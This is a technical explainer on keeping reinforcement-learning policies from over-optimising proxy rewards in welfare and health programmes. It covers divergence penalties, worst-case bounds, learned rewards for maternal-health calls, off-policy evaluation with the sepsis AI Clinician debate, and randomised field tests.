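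In a hypothetical programme, one kind of pushy call permanently destroys a woman's trust. The base policy makes such a call in 1% of weeks, and the new policy in 2%, so the two policies agree in at least 97% of weeks. After a year, 59% of women still trust the programme under the base policy, but only 35% do under the new one. A penalty on actions measures the one-point difference each week, whereas a penalty on occupancy measures how much more time women spend without trust.

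Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a very broad class of penalties on action differences, there is a problem in which some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the base policy. In their more realistic glucose simulation, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy looks similar at each decision, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. In a contextual bandit the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because actions don't affect later situations.

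The choice of divergence matters too. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows slowly when a rare situation becomes common. In the example of the pretended listening, the KL divergence is about 1.5 and the chi-squared divergence is about 90. If those weeks had been ten times rarer under the old policy, the KL divergence would rise only to 2.2, while the chi-squared divergence would rise to about 900. The chi-squared divergence therefore suits a designer who worries most about situations in which nobody has ever checked the proxy.

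### The simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in several simulations, including three that Pan and colleagues had used earlier. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets the lockdown level and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In the glucose simulation, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. The table gives the true reward in each simulation, where numbers closer to zero are better.

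| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |

The policies were far worse than the base policy in all three without a penalty, but better than it in all three with the best occupancy penalty. With the best penalties on actions, the pandemic and glucose results were about the same as the base policy's.

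The penalty allowed 86% of the possible improvement in the glucose simulation but only 21% in the pandemic simulation, where the best policy is probably far from what governments did in practice. The pandemic figure of −10.24 came from a KL penalty on occupancy. The best result with the chi-squared penalty, the one recommended on theoretical grounds, was −10.68.

These figures are too optimistic for a real programme, because the researchers tried many penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A programme can't do that when its welfare outcome is hidden. In the glucose simulation, only three of the seven strengths tried for the penalty behind the −47.6 result beat the base policy. The weakest gave −164.0 and the strongest gave −113.3, so choosing the heaviest penalty as a precaution would also have left the simulated patient worse off than the base policy would have.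 In theory, a heavy enough penalty keeps the policy at the base, so this result probably reflects the difficulty of estimating the divergence and training against it.

### The worst reward that fits the correlation

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a stricter approach. The designer considers every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and chooses the policy whose result is best under the least favourable of them. Because this inner problem has an exact solution, the method needs no list of candidate rewards. With the proxy rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and $g$ as the new policy's gain in it, the worst case in standard deviations of true reward is

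$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

Subtracting $g^2$ makes this bound tighter than the earlier one. Part of any shift in occupancy is needed to raise the proxy at all, and the correlation already accounts for that part's effect on the true reward. Only the rest of the shift can lower the true reward without affecting the proxy. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.5, the guaranteed gain at a divergence of 0.25 is now 0.40 instead of 0.25. At a divergence of 1 the bound is about −0.12, so it still doesn't guarantee any gain.

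Liu and colleagues criticise the earlier work for using the true reward to choose its penalty, and they use the worst-case result to choose $r$ instead. Their chosen policy beat the base policy on the true reward, scoring −11.01 against −12.01 in the pandemic simulation and −48.2 thousand against −79.7 thousand in the glucose simulation. (Their estimates for the base policies differ slightly from those in the table.) This is encouraging because a programme could choose $r$ the same way without seeing the outcome.

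In their full results, the base policy's worst-case score is exactly zero, because every reward in the set gives it the same average. The chosen policies scored lower, at −63.29 and −1.71. They did well in the simulations, but the guarantee did not cover that improvement, because by the method's own standard the programme should have kept the base policy.

The second problem is that assuming a weaker correlation did not make training safer. In each of these two simulations, the six lowest of the nine values of $r$ tried produced policies with less true reward than the base policy. Liu and colleagues advise starting with a moderate value when $r$ is unknown, but the moderate values in their traffic and plant-watering tests were 0.3 to 0.4, which did badly here.

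It is better to estimate $r$ by measuring the outcome for a sample of cases under the base policy. Liu and colleagues suggest computing a confidence interval for $r$ and planning for its lower end. With 100 cases and an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. At a divergence of 0.25, using 0.72 instead of 0.8 in the first bound reduces the guaranteed gain modestly, from 0.25 to 0.21. A health programme would still have to decide how to compare one outcome per woman with a proxy recorded every week.

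If the designer can list every feature that might matter, they can use a variant of the method that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of those features. The worst-case weights show which feature a policy neglects most, so staff can discuss it. The variant lost much of its advantage when the researchers evaluated it on features missing from the list.

### When to stop optimising

Instead of a penalty, a designer can use a stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues give one in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, based on the geometry described earlier. The designer assumes that the true reward points within some angle $\theta$ of the proxy. At each stage, let $\varphi$ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the optimiser is moving. The direction of movement is then at most $\varphi + \theta$ away from the true reward, and the true reward rises as long as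 that sum is below 90 degrees. The optimiser should therefore stop once

$$\varphi > 90^\circ - \theta$$

The earlier example with persons A and B had a single call to allocate, and health peaked when the software called A with probability 0.62 and B with probability 0.38. With these two probabilities as coordinates, the proxy and health are 41 degrees apart. The optimiser at first moves straight along the proxy, so $\varphi$ is zero. When it reaches the capacity limit and begins to move calls from B to A, $\varphi$ jumps to 76 degrees. The two angles then add up to 117 degrees, and the rule stops the optimiser exactly at the peak, with 0.26 units of health.

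A designer who assumed that the two rewards were within 10 degrees would have let the optimiser continue, and health would have fallen to 0.15. Like the correlation, the angle has to come from outcome data or judgement, because listening records contain no information about it. Stopping early also doesn't find the best policy, which is always to call B and would produce 0.44 units of health. An optimiser that follows listening never reaches that policy, however early it stops.

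### What a limit preserves

All these methods measure success against the base policy. If the base policy is already close to the best, the bound implies that a new policy with a positive guarantee is too. If the base policy is poor or unfair, the limit partly preserves it.

Suppose city women have been getting 95% of the calls and village women 5%, although the two groups are the same size. Over the calls alone, moving to an equal split has a chi-squared divergence of 4.26, while moving from an equal split to 95:5 has a divergence of 0.81. Since the penalty depends on the square root of the divergence, it is more than twice as large for correcting the inequality as for creating it. If the programme has never called village women, the divergence is infinite, and no gain in the proxy can outweigh the penalty for starting to call them.

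The method rates a policy as risky when there is little evidence about its effects, and there is little evidence about the effects of helping a group that was neglected in the past. The result for that group is therefore the same as if the method were designed to favour city women.

The base policy in these formulas doesn't have to be the one in use. A programme can first run a fairer policy designed by staff, check the proxy against outcomes under that policy, and then limit how far the software can move from it. It can also reserve some calls for random allocation, so that every group appears in the records. Either way, someone has to decide what a good starting point is before the optimiser runs.

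### Learning a reward from health experts' goals

Limiting the optimiser does not change the reward $R(s)=s$, which counts every engaged week equally. ARMMAN's staff objected to the results of that reward. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) reports from interviews that the software gave similar priority to mothers with very different risks of pregnancy complications. ARMMAN gives a mother one point each for low education, low income and not owning her phone. Staff thought calls mattered less to mothers with 0 or 1 points, who have other people and services to turn to.

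A reward rewritten by hand can still leave out many of the people it is meant to favour. Jain and colleagues gave low-risk mothers a reward of 0.3 whether they listened or not, so that calling them could not increase the reward. For high-risk mothers, they kept the reward at 1 for listening and 0 for not listening. In simulation, 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers then had no chance of getting a call. The new reward still treated all high-risk mothers alike, so the Whittle index remained highest for those whose listening responded most to a call.

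Their alternative, called WHIRL, uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Usually an expert demonstrates the right decisions, but no expert can decide by hand which 71 of 2,127 mothers should get a call every week. The method therefore asks for a goal at the level of groups and goes through these steps:

1. A manager looks at who received calls over the past ten weeks and gives an instruction, such as to move calls from mothers with 0 or 1 risk points to those with 2 or 3.
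2. The software rewrites the old records accordingly, picking at random within each group.
3. It searches for a reward for each mother in each state that would make the rewritten decisions as likely as possible.
4. It simulates the next ten weeks under the old and new rewards, and the manager accepts the change or gives another instruction.

The search in the third step maximises

$$\sum_{\text{records}}\ \sum_{h}\sum_{i} \log P\left(a_{h,i} \mid s_h, \pi_R\right)$$

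where $a_{h,i}$ is the rewritten decision for mother $i$ in week $h$, $s_h$ is the state of all the mothers that week, and $\pi_R$ is the soft Whittle policy under the candidate reward $R$. The gradient has the same chain of derivatives as decision-focused learning, except that it ends in the reward instead of the transition probabilities.

With the rewards WHIRL learned, only 7 of the 597 high-risk mothers had no chance of a call. The random choice within groups explains much of the difference. To reproduce an even spread of calls, the software has to give higher rewards to mothers who respond less.

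This also means that nobody should read the learned rewards as estimates of health. Persons A and B had engagement indices of 0.73 and 0.44. If a manager wants them to have equal chances of a call, the software must set B's reward about 1.7 times as high as A's, whatever an engaged week does for either woman's health. A manager who believed that B benefits more could arrive at the same ratio, so the rewards don't show whether the reason was fairness or health.

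Jain and colleagues also tried more specific instructions.

| Calls moved towards | Change in that group's calls | Change in that group's listening |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers with less education | +25% | +0.4% |
| Mothers who don't own their phone | +54% | +1% |
| Mothers whose listening responds most to a call | +260% | +11% |

The first two groups gain very little listening, but giving them priority can still be right if a week of listening is worth much more to them, or if the programme owes them a fair share of calls. The simulation can't test the first reason because it includes listening but no health outcomes. ARMMAN had found that the risk score is strongly related to later health, which helps identify who is likely to do badly, but the programme also needs to know whom a call would help. A mother may be at high risk because she can't reach a clinic, and a recorded message won't change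 that. ARMMAN had not yet used the method at the time of the paper.

The instructions can also have side effects. In one test, the state recorded whether a mother had listened in each of the past three weeks, and the manager asked for calls to go to mothers who had mostly stopped. Mothers who had missed only the latest week also got more calls, although the instruction was to move calls away from them. Jain and colleagues think the learned reward discouraged the worse state those mothers would probably enter next. The manager may well have wanted this, but the team discovered it only by comparing calls before and after the instruction.

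### Rewards written by language models

A manager can also state a priority in ordinary language and have a language model write the reward as computer code. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks in Public Health*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed this for ARMMAN's calls. The language model proposes several reward functions, a simulator predicts the effects of each, and the model uses those results to revise its proposals. They demonstrated the method only in simulation.

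Asked to favour low-income mothers, a model might write a reward that triples the value of their engaged weeks:

$$R_i(s) = s\,\left(1 + 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{mother } i \text{ has a low income}]\right)$$

The code is easy to read, unlike thousands of learned numbers. Its effects are harder to predict, because the index combines the new weights with how each woman responds to calls. The example below shows what might happen in an invented programme with 100 calls a week.

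| Group | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, owns a phone | 20 | 60 |
| Low income, shares a phone | 20 | 25 |
| Higher income, owns a phone | 30 | 15 |
| Higher income, shares a phone | 30 | 0 |

Low-income mothers get 85 calls instead of 40, as the manager asked. But mothers who share a phone get 25 instead of 50, and the instruction didn't mention phones. If the manager checked only income, the change would look like a complete success. Before accepting the code, the manager needs to see the change for every group that matters to the programme, including groups defined by a combination of characteristics.

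A language model can draw on general medical knowledge, such as the danger of anaemia in pregnancy, and may suggest features that a designer would forget. But it has no information about how a call affects the health of a particular group in Mumbai unless somebody has measured that effect. The simulator's feedback covers only calls and listening, so repeated revision can make the reward match the manager's words more closely without making it a better measure of health. A correlation estimated for the old reward also doesn't apply to a new one, so a programme that limits its optimiser has to estimate the correlation again after each rewrite.

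### Choosing how to weigh different groups

When a change in the reward helps some groups and leaves others worse off, somebody has to weigh the gains against the losses. In *Balancing Act* (2024), by Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, the language model still proposes candidate rewards but no longer chooses among them. A separate component chooses using a social welfare function, a formula that turns the results for different people or groups into one score. The user selects this function.

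Three common formulas are the sum of the groups' gains, the product of those gains, and the smallest gain. They can produce completely different rankings, as in this invented comparison of gains in listening.

| Candidate reward | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 14 | 3.5 |

The sum selects X, the product selects Y, and the smallest gain selects Z. The formula makes the value judgement explicit, so managers and the women they serve can debate it in advance. It also works with the existing software. The Whittle index requires a reward that adds up across women. The product and the smallest gain do not, but the formula is only used to compare the simulated results of candidate rewards, and each candidate can still add up across women.

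A formula can select the wrong candidate if it uses the wrong quantities. Suppose a week of listening is worth one unit of health in group 1 and three in group 2. In units of health, the sums for X, Y and Z are 12, 15 and 14.5, so the sum now selects Y. The smallest gains become 3, 6 and 4, so the rule that maximises the smallest gain also selects Y. A programme that values health but applied either rule to weeks of listening would have chosen the wrong candidate.

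Y has the highest product in both cases, because tripling one group's gains triples every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. A programme that doesn't know how much listening is worth to each group might therefore prefer to use the product. But the product protects against this uncertainty only if health rises in proportion to listening within each group. If listening does nothing for group 2, or harms it, Y will still have the highest product of listening gains.

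## Checking a policy on past records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a trained policy would do before it affects anyone, using records that the programme made under its old policy. ARMMAN's decision-focused training already uses such an estimate to adjust its network. Managers deciding whether to launch a policy should compute the estimate from records not used in training, because a policy fitted to chance patterns in one set of records will look good on that same set.

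### Reweighting the past

Old records include some people who happened to get exactly what the new policy would have given them. Importance weighting counts these people more heavily, to make up for all those whom the old policy treated differently. The weight of person $i$ is

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_0(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_0$ is the old one and $T$ is the number of steps. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of $w_i G_i$, where $G_i$ is the person's return. This estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are right and the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one would take.

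The weights cause difficulty because they multiply across steps. Suppose the new policy always prescribes one particular action, and the old policy took it half the time. Each step where the recorded action matches the new policy's doubles the person's weight, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero.

| Steps | Weight of a full match | Share of records that match | Matches among 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
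| 1 | 2 | 50% | 2,500 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 156 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | Almost certainly none |

After ten steps, about five of the 5,000 people determine the result. Analysts can detect this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which here is also about five.

The weights grow faster when a service is scarce. If the old policy phoned 18 of 639 women at random each week, each call the new policy would also have made multiplies that woman's weight by 35.5. Two such calls in ten weeks give her a weight of nearly 1,600 if the new policy would also not have called her in the other eight.

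This weighting works worst for late outcomes. A reward recorded every week is multiplied only by the weights up to that week, so in the table's example a woman's listening in week one has a weight of 2. Her health at the end of week ten is multiplied by the weights from all ten weeks. Past records are therefore much better for evaluating an early proxy than the outcome it stands in for.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased in small samples. Analysts also cap extreme weights. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) restricts each patient's weight to between $10^{-30}$ and $10^{10}$, which suggests how widely the weights can vary. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reduces the largest 0.1%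 of weights to the 99.9th percentile. Capping stops a few patients from dominating the estimate, but it gives too little weight to the records that most resemble the new policy.

In model-based evaluation, the analyst fits transition probabilities and rewards to the records, then simulates the new policy in the fitted model. This uses everyone's data and gives a much less variable estimate than weighting does, but the estimate is wrong if the model is wrong.

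A doubly robust estimate combines the two. For a single decision about a person with characteristics $x$, where the new policy picks $\pi(x)$, it is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat q(x_i, \pi(x_i)) + \frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i = \pi(x_i)]}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\,\bigl(r_i - \hat q(x_i, a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\hat q$ is the model's prediction of the reward $r$. The Audited Surrogate Bandit corrects its predictions in the same way. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. But with many steps, the correction still contains the same huge weights.

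### What the records leave open

All of these methods estimate the reward in the records. If that reward is listening, even a perfect estimate would not have shown that health fell among the women who only pretended to listen.

Records also contain no evidence about actions that nobody tried. If the old policy never called women in certain villages, the formula divides by zero for them. Software may still produce an estimate, because weighted importance sampling drops those women, while a model extrapolates from women elsewhere.

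A less visible problem arises when staff didn't record some of the reasons for their decisions. Suppose half of the families known to a home-visiting service are in crisis. Caseworkers can tell which ones from a phone call, but the database has no field for it.

| Family | Share visited | Good outcome with a visit | Good outcome without a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Not in crisis | 20% | 90% | 70% |

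A visit raises every family's chance of doing well by 20 percentage points. But in the records, 58% of visited families do well, compared with 62% of the others, so visits seem to do harm. This is confounding, which means that something missing from the records affected both which families were visited and how well they did. More records of the same kind would not correct the error, and neither would a doubly robust estimate, because both of its parts use the same incomplete data. If the service had chosen at random which families to visit within some group, comparing the visited and unvisited families in that group would have given the right answer.

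#### A correction for hidden reasons

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) try to recover information missing from the records. In their example, a doctor knows whether a patient is at high or low risk, but the records contain only a severity level, the treatment and the reward. Risk affects how severity changes, so the method uses the patient's previous and present severity levels as indirect measurements of risk.

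For each step $k$, it computes a matrix from the recorded levels $Y$ and treatments $a$:

$$W_k = P(Y_k \mid Y_{k-1}, a_k)^{-1}\; P(Y_k, y_{k-1} \mid Y_{k-2}, a_{k-1})$$

Capital letters stand for all possible levels and $y_{k-1}$ for the recorded level. Every probability in this formula comes from the records. A chain of these matrices replaces the hidden risk in the formula for the expected reward under a new policy. The planner then uses the result in the Bellman equation.

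The proof needs three assumptions that a programme would have to defend:

- The hidden factor must persist. A patient's general frailty might qualify, but not a worry that a caseworker hears in one phone call.
- The matrices must have inverses, which roughly means that different hidden conditions have to leave different patterns in the records.
- There must be an extra observation from before the first decision to stand in for the patient's hidden starting condition.

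Venkatesh and Malikopoulos tested the method on a simulated nine-hour stay in intensive care. Its policy collected about 1.4% more reward than one learned from the records without correction, and the model forecast patients' severity more accurately from the second hour on. This evidence is thin even for a simulation. The test has eight full states (four severity levels in each of two risk groups), so the matrix linking the states to the four levels is not square and has no ordinary inverse. The proof therefore doesn't seem to cover the test case. The method also corrects only the reward, and its transition probabilities are still averages over the patients whom doctors chose to treat in each way.

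For most programmes, it is easier to record the reason for each decision or to make a small share of decisions at random.

### Predicting a long outcome from a short trial

Importance weighting can't evaluate a policy that uses a new drug or a new kind of visit. Nam and colleagues propose running such a policy briefly and using old records to predict the later outcomes. Unlike the surrogate index for a single treatment, their method still works when the policy continues after the short trial ends.

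Suppose an old treatment works for half of patients and a new one for 70%, and recovery shows by day five. The method's main assumption is that patients who have recovered by then do equally well whichever of the two treatments they continue on. If that holds, old records can supply the later outcomes, provided they include every kind of early history that the new policy produces.

The analyst first uses the old records to fit a function $f$ that predicts the full return $G$ from the first $h$ steps $\tau$, and then averages its predictions over the people in the short trial. A doubly robust version adds a correction from the old records:

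$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\sum_{\text{new}} f(\tau) + \frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}}\sum_{\text{old}} \rho(\tau)\,\bigl(G - f(\tau)\bigr)$$

The weight $\rho(\tau)$ is the probability of an early history $\tau$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The analyst can estimate it by training a classifier to tell which policy a history came from. The weight depends only on what happened to people and not on which actions they got, so the new policy can include actions that the old one never used.

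In a small artificial problem, Nam and colleagues made each part of the method inaccurate in turn, by fitting a straight line to a curved relationship or adding large errors to the weights. The weighted prediction in the table fits $f$ mainly to histories that are common under the new policy.

| Method | Error, both parts right | Error, wrong prediction model | Error, wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|
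| Prediction only | 0.002 | 0.914 | 0.002 |
| Weighted prediction | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.388 |
| Doubly robust | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The doubly robust version was never the best when the simple prediction model was right, but it was the only one that did well in all three cases.

The larger tests used two medical simulators. In the sepsis simulator, patients had up to 20 steps of treatment, ending in a reward of 1 for discharge or −1 for death. The old policy used antibiotics and ventilation, and the new one could also give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The analysts had 5,000 full records from the old policy and 500 short ones from the new. The true value was −0.006 for the new policy and −0.178 for the old one. Predictions made after only two steps were off by 0.03 to 0.04, much less than the 0.172 difference between the policies. Following 500 patients to the end gave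 an error of 0.02.

The HIV simulator had 200 steps, with 2,500 full records and 500 short ones. The new policy replaced small doses with none. The results here are much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The paper labels the errors as mean squared errors, but subtracting them from the true values gives almost the same number for every policy, so they are probably plain differences. If so, the simple predictions after 20 steps for four of the eight new policies tested were as follows.

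| True value of the new policy | Reported error | Implied prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 342.5 | 6.4 | 336.1 |
| 350.6 | 12.8 | 337.7 |
| 404.9 | 67.2 | 337.7 |
| 419.9 | 82.2 | 337.7 |

The old policy's value was 337.0, so the method predicted roughly the old result whatever the new policy was. The weighted predictions were consistent with a value of about 350 for all eight policies. That value captures about a fifth of the gain in the main test and doesn't separate good policies from mediocre ones. Waiting for 50 steps helped only a little. By then, assuming the latest reward would continue gave a smaller error than any version of the method.

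The likely reason is that the policies kept producing different results after the early window, which violates the main assumption. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption probably doesn't hold in their simulators. They also report very small p-values for the difference between old and new policies, but these tests treat predicted outcomes as observed, so biased predictions can easily produce small p-values. Before relying on the method for a new policy, a programme could try it on two of its past policies whose long-run results it already knows.

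### When the usual checks mislead

Online marketing has the same problem of late outcomes, but far more data. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) describe a large marketplace that sends each user one of about five push notifications. The outcome is a conversion (such as a purchase or booking) within 30 days, and the software learns from a proxy that is available sooner. They recommend five checks, in order, before trusting any estimated gain: whether the proxy tracks the outcome, whether choosing a notification for each user is worthwhile, whether the software can learn from the proxy quickly enough, whether the estimates are sound, and how long the results will take.

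They found that three standard checks could mislead, and showed this on data where they knew the right answer.

The first was a narrow confidence interval. In click records from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, the true click rate of one policy was 0.420%. A purely model-based estimate gave an interval of 0.438% to 0.474%, which excludes the true rate. The intervals from importance weighting were about 20 times as wide and did include it, but they were too wide to be of much use. Their width fairly reflected how little could be learned from those records.

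The second tested whether the actions differ in their average results. Lee and colleagues simulated five types of user and five messages. Users convert with probability 0.40 if they get the message that suits their type and 0.15 otherwise. Every message then has an average conversion rate of 0.20, and the test correctly found no difference between them. A team that stopped there would have missed a policy that doubles conversions by matching messages to user types.

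The third was a single estimate of the value of training on each reward. Two simulated rewards favoured the same policy, but the software could observe one every time and the other in only 10% of cases. Training on the whole data set at once gave equally good policies with either reward. When the researchers replayed the data one event at a time, as a live system would receive them, the policy trained on the frequently observed reward was ahead by up to 50 percentage points early on. Proxies like weekly listening have this advantage, but it helps only if they favour the right policy.

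The most useful part of Lee and colleagues' method for welfare programmes may be the check that the proxy and the outcome move in the same direction. Analysts often correlate the two across people. Lee and colleagues also correlate the average proxy with the average outcome across actions, because the policy chooses between actions. In one simulation, the correlation was +0.77 across users but −1 across messages, and the policy that maximised the proxy got half as many conversions as random choice. With only two actions, such as calling or not calling, the correlation across actions can only be +1 or −1, so a phone programme would have to compare effects across groups of women instead.

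A policy can also appear to benefit from personal targeting when it doesn't. In simulated data where users' characteristics made no difference, a personalised policy still beat random choice by 11.6%, entirely because it avoided the worse messages. It did no better than sending everyone the best single message. A programme should therefore compare its policy with the best simple rule as well as with random choice.

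The constants in these simulations are illustrative. Lee and colleagues chose 0.40 and 0.15 to create a clear contrast, and used five messages and a 70:30 split between training and test data as defaults. The doubling of conversions follows directly from those choices, and the 50-point lead also depends on the set-up, so neither result is a forecast for a real system. Lee and colleagues deliberately give no numerical pass marks.

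The evidence from the marketplace itself is weaker. The same-day signal it had been using correlated positively with conversion across users, but across the five messages the correlation was about −0.8. Ranking five messages at random would produce a correlation that low about 7% of the time. In a later live test with a reward chosen by the protocol, conversions did not improve overall. The researchers attribute this to the messages being too alike. They have not yet run the decisive comparison, which would randomly assign users to the old or new reward.

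### The case of sepsis

Judging a policy on past records is hard even when the reward is the welfare outcome itself. One example is the treatment of sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used hospital records to train a policy that chose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Their model had 750 patient states and four-hour steps, and its returns ranged from −100 to +100 depending on survival at 90 days. They based the reward on survival because treatment that improves early signs such as blood pressure can reduce long-term survival.

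They claimed that the policy's value was on average reliably higher than that of clinicians' treatment decisions. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors had given doses that matched the policy's. Imperial College London announced the work with the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

Jeter and colleagues objected in 2019 that under the same kind of evaluation, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors. This can happen when the untreated patients are less ill. In an invented example with 1,000 patients, 700 are mildly ill, get no drugs, and survive 95% of the time. The other 300 are severely ill, all get drugs, and survive 60% of the time. Weighted importance sampling evaluates the no-drug policy using only patients who got no drugs, so it estimates 95% survival, compared with an actual 84.5%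 under the doctors. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* also attributes the result to doctors rarely withholding treatment from critical patients.

In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues accept that the no-drug score comes from the healthiest patients. They argue that the same bias can't explain their own policy's score, because their policy gives more vasopressors than doctors do. This is a reasonable answer to the specific charge, but if the estimator can rate a lethal policy above the doctors, a high score alone can't establish that another policy is safe.

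The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, each step where a doctor took the recommended action would multiply the patient's weight by at least 20. The average record had about 14 steps, so even if doctors chose the recommended action half the time at every step, a 14-step record that matched the policy throughout would have a weight of 16,384.

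Komorowski and colleagues also simulated the doctors' own policy in their model and got a mortality of 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. A model should pass this test, but passing doesn't rule out confounding. In the home-visiting example, the misleading figures of 58% and 62% reproduce the old policy's overall result exactly. Komorowski and colleagues described their system as nowhere near ready for clinical use and called for prospective testing.

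Later studies have revealed more of the problem but have not solved it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician and found a similar estimated value on held-out records, but using the same method on similar records can reproduce the same bias. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes one likely source of bias. Doctors often withdraw vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care, and the records don't label that decision.

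*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared a standard estimate with one that allows for treatments missing from the records. The figures are estimated organ failure scores with 95% intervals, and lower scores are better.

| Policy | Standard estimate | Allowing for hidden treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Always give intravenous fluids | 66.3 (63.8 to 68.8) | 62.1 (60.2 to 64.0) |
| Never give them | 67.2 (62.4 to 71.9) | 68.6 (67.0 to 70.2) |

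The standard estimate shows no clear difference, while the other strongly favours fluids. The same records therefore support different conclusions depending on what the analyst assumes about missing data.

The length of the time step also affects the results. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found the best overall results with steps of one or two hours instead of the usual four, although the pattern varied with the learning method. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used a simulated trial to show that policies trained on fixed intervals perform poorly when decisions come at irregular times, a problem that evaluation on records with the same fixed intervals cannot detect.

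Randomised trials found no difference in outcomes between generous and restrictive use of fluids, according to *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026). Individual patients may still need different amounts, and learned policies try to exploit this. But none of the studies of learned policies discussed here tested on patients whether following such a policy lowers mortality.

### A checklist before launch

A policy that passes all of the following steps is ready for a limited field test. The order matters because a good result on a later step means little if the policy has failed an earlier one.

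1. Compare the proxy with the welfare outcome across actions and groups of people, using an old trial or survey. Stop if the actions or people that the proxy favours gain less on the outcome than the alternatives, or if nobody has ever measured the outcome.
2. Count how often the old policy took the new policy's actions in each group. Stop if a group that the new policy would treat differently has few or no such records.
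3. Ask staff how they made past decisions. Stop if they used unrecorded information that also affects the outcome, unless the records include enough decisions made at random.
4. Compute the effective sample size. Stop if a handful of people determine the result.
5. Evaluate the old policy and a plainly bad one, such as helping nobody. Stop if the method misses the old policy's known result or gives the bad policy a good score.
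6. Compare the importance-weighted, model-based and doubly robust estimates of the gain over the base policy. Stop if they disagree about its direction, or if a properly computed interval includes a loss that the programme could not accept.
7. Compare the policy with the best simple rule that staff could apply by hand. Stop if the simple rule does about as well, and test that rule instead.
8. Work out when a field test would deliver enough welfare outcomes. Stop if managers would have to decide on a full launch before then.

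## Testing the policy against the outcome in the field

Past records can rule out a bad policy, but only a field test can show whether people are better off under a new one. The usual test is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets help. That doesn't work directly here because the software's choice of whom to help is what is being tested, so the trial has to randomise something else.

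### Randomising when the policy ranks people

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) describes a suitable design. Researchers divide everyone at random into two arms and use the index to rank the women in each. Health workers phone the women at the top of the list in the policy arm, but nobody phones those at the top of the list in the control arm. The researchers then compare these two top-ranked groups.

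Earlier trials compared everyone in one arm with everyone in the other. Let each arm have $n$ women, of whom the index selects $k$, and let $Y_i$ be a woman's outcome. The two estimates of the effect of one call are

$$\hat\theta_{\text{arms}} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{\text{policy arm}} Y_i - \sum_{\text{control arm}} Y_i\right), \qquad \hat\theta_{\text{lists}} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{\text{policy list}} Y_i - \sum_{\text{control list}} Y_i\right)$$

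Both estimates are right on average, because the outcomes of women who get no call in either arm cancel out in expectation. In a single trial they never cancel exactly, and the first estimate includes all of the resulting noise. In an invented example, each arm has 10,000 women, the index selects 1,000 of them, about half of all women achieve a yes-or-no outcome, and a call raises a woman's chance of achieving it by 6 percentage points.

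| | Whole arms | Lists only |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared in each arm | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected difference (points) | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Standard error (points) | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Difference divided by its standard error | 0.85 | 2.7 |

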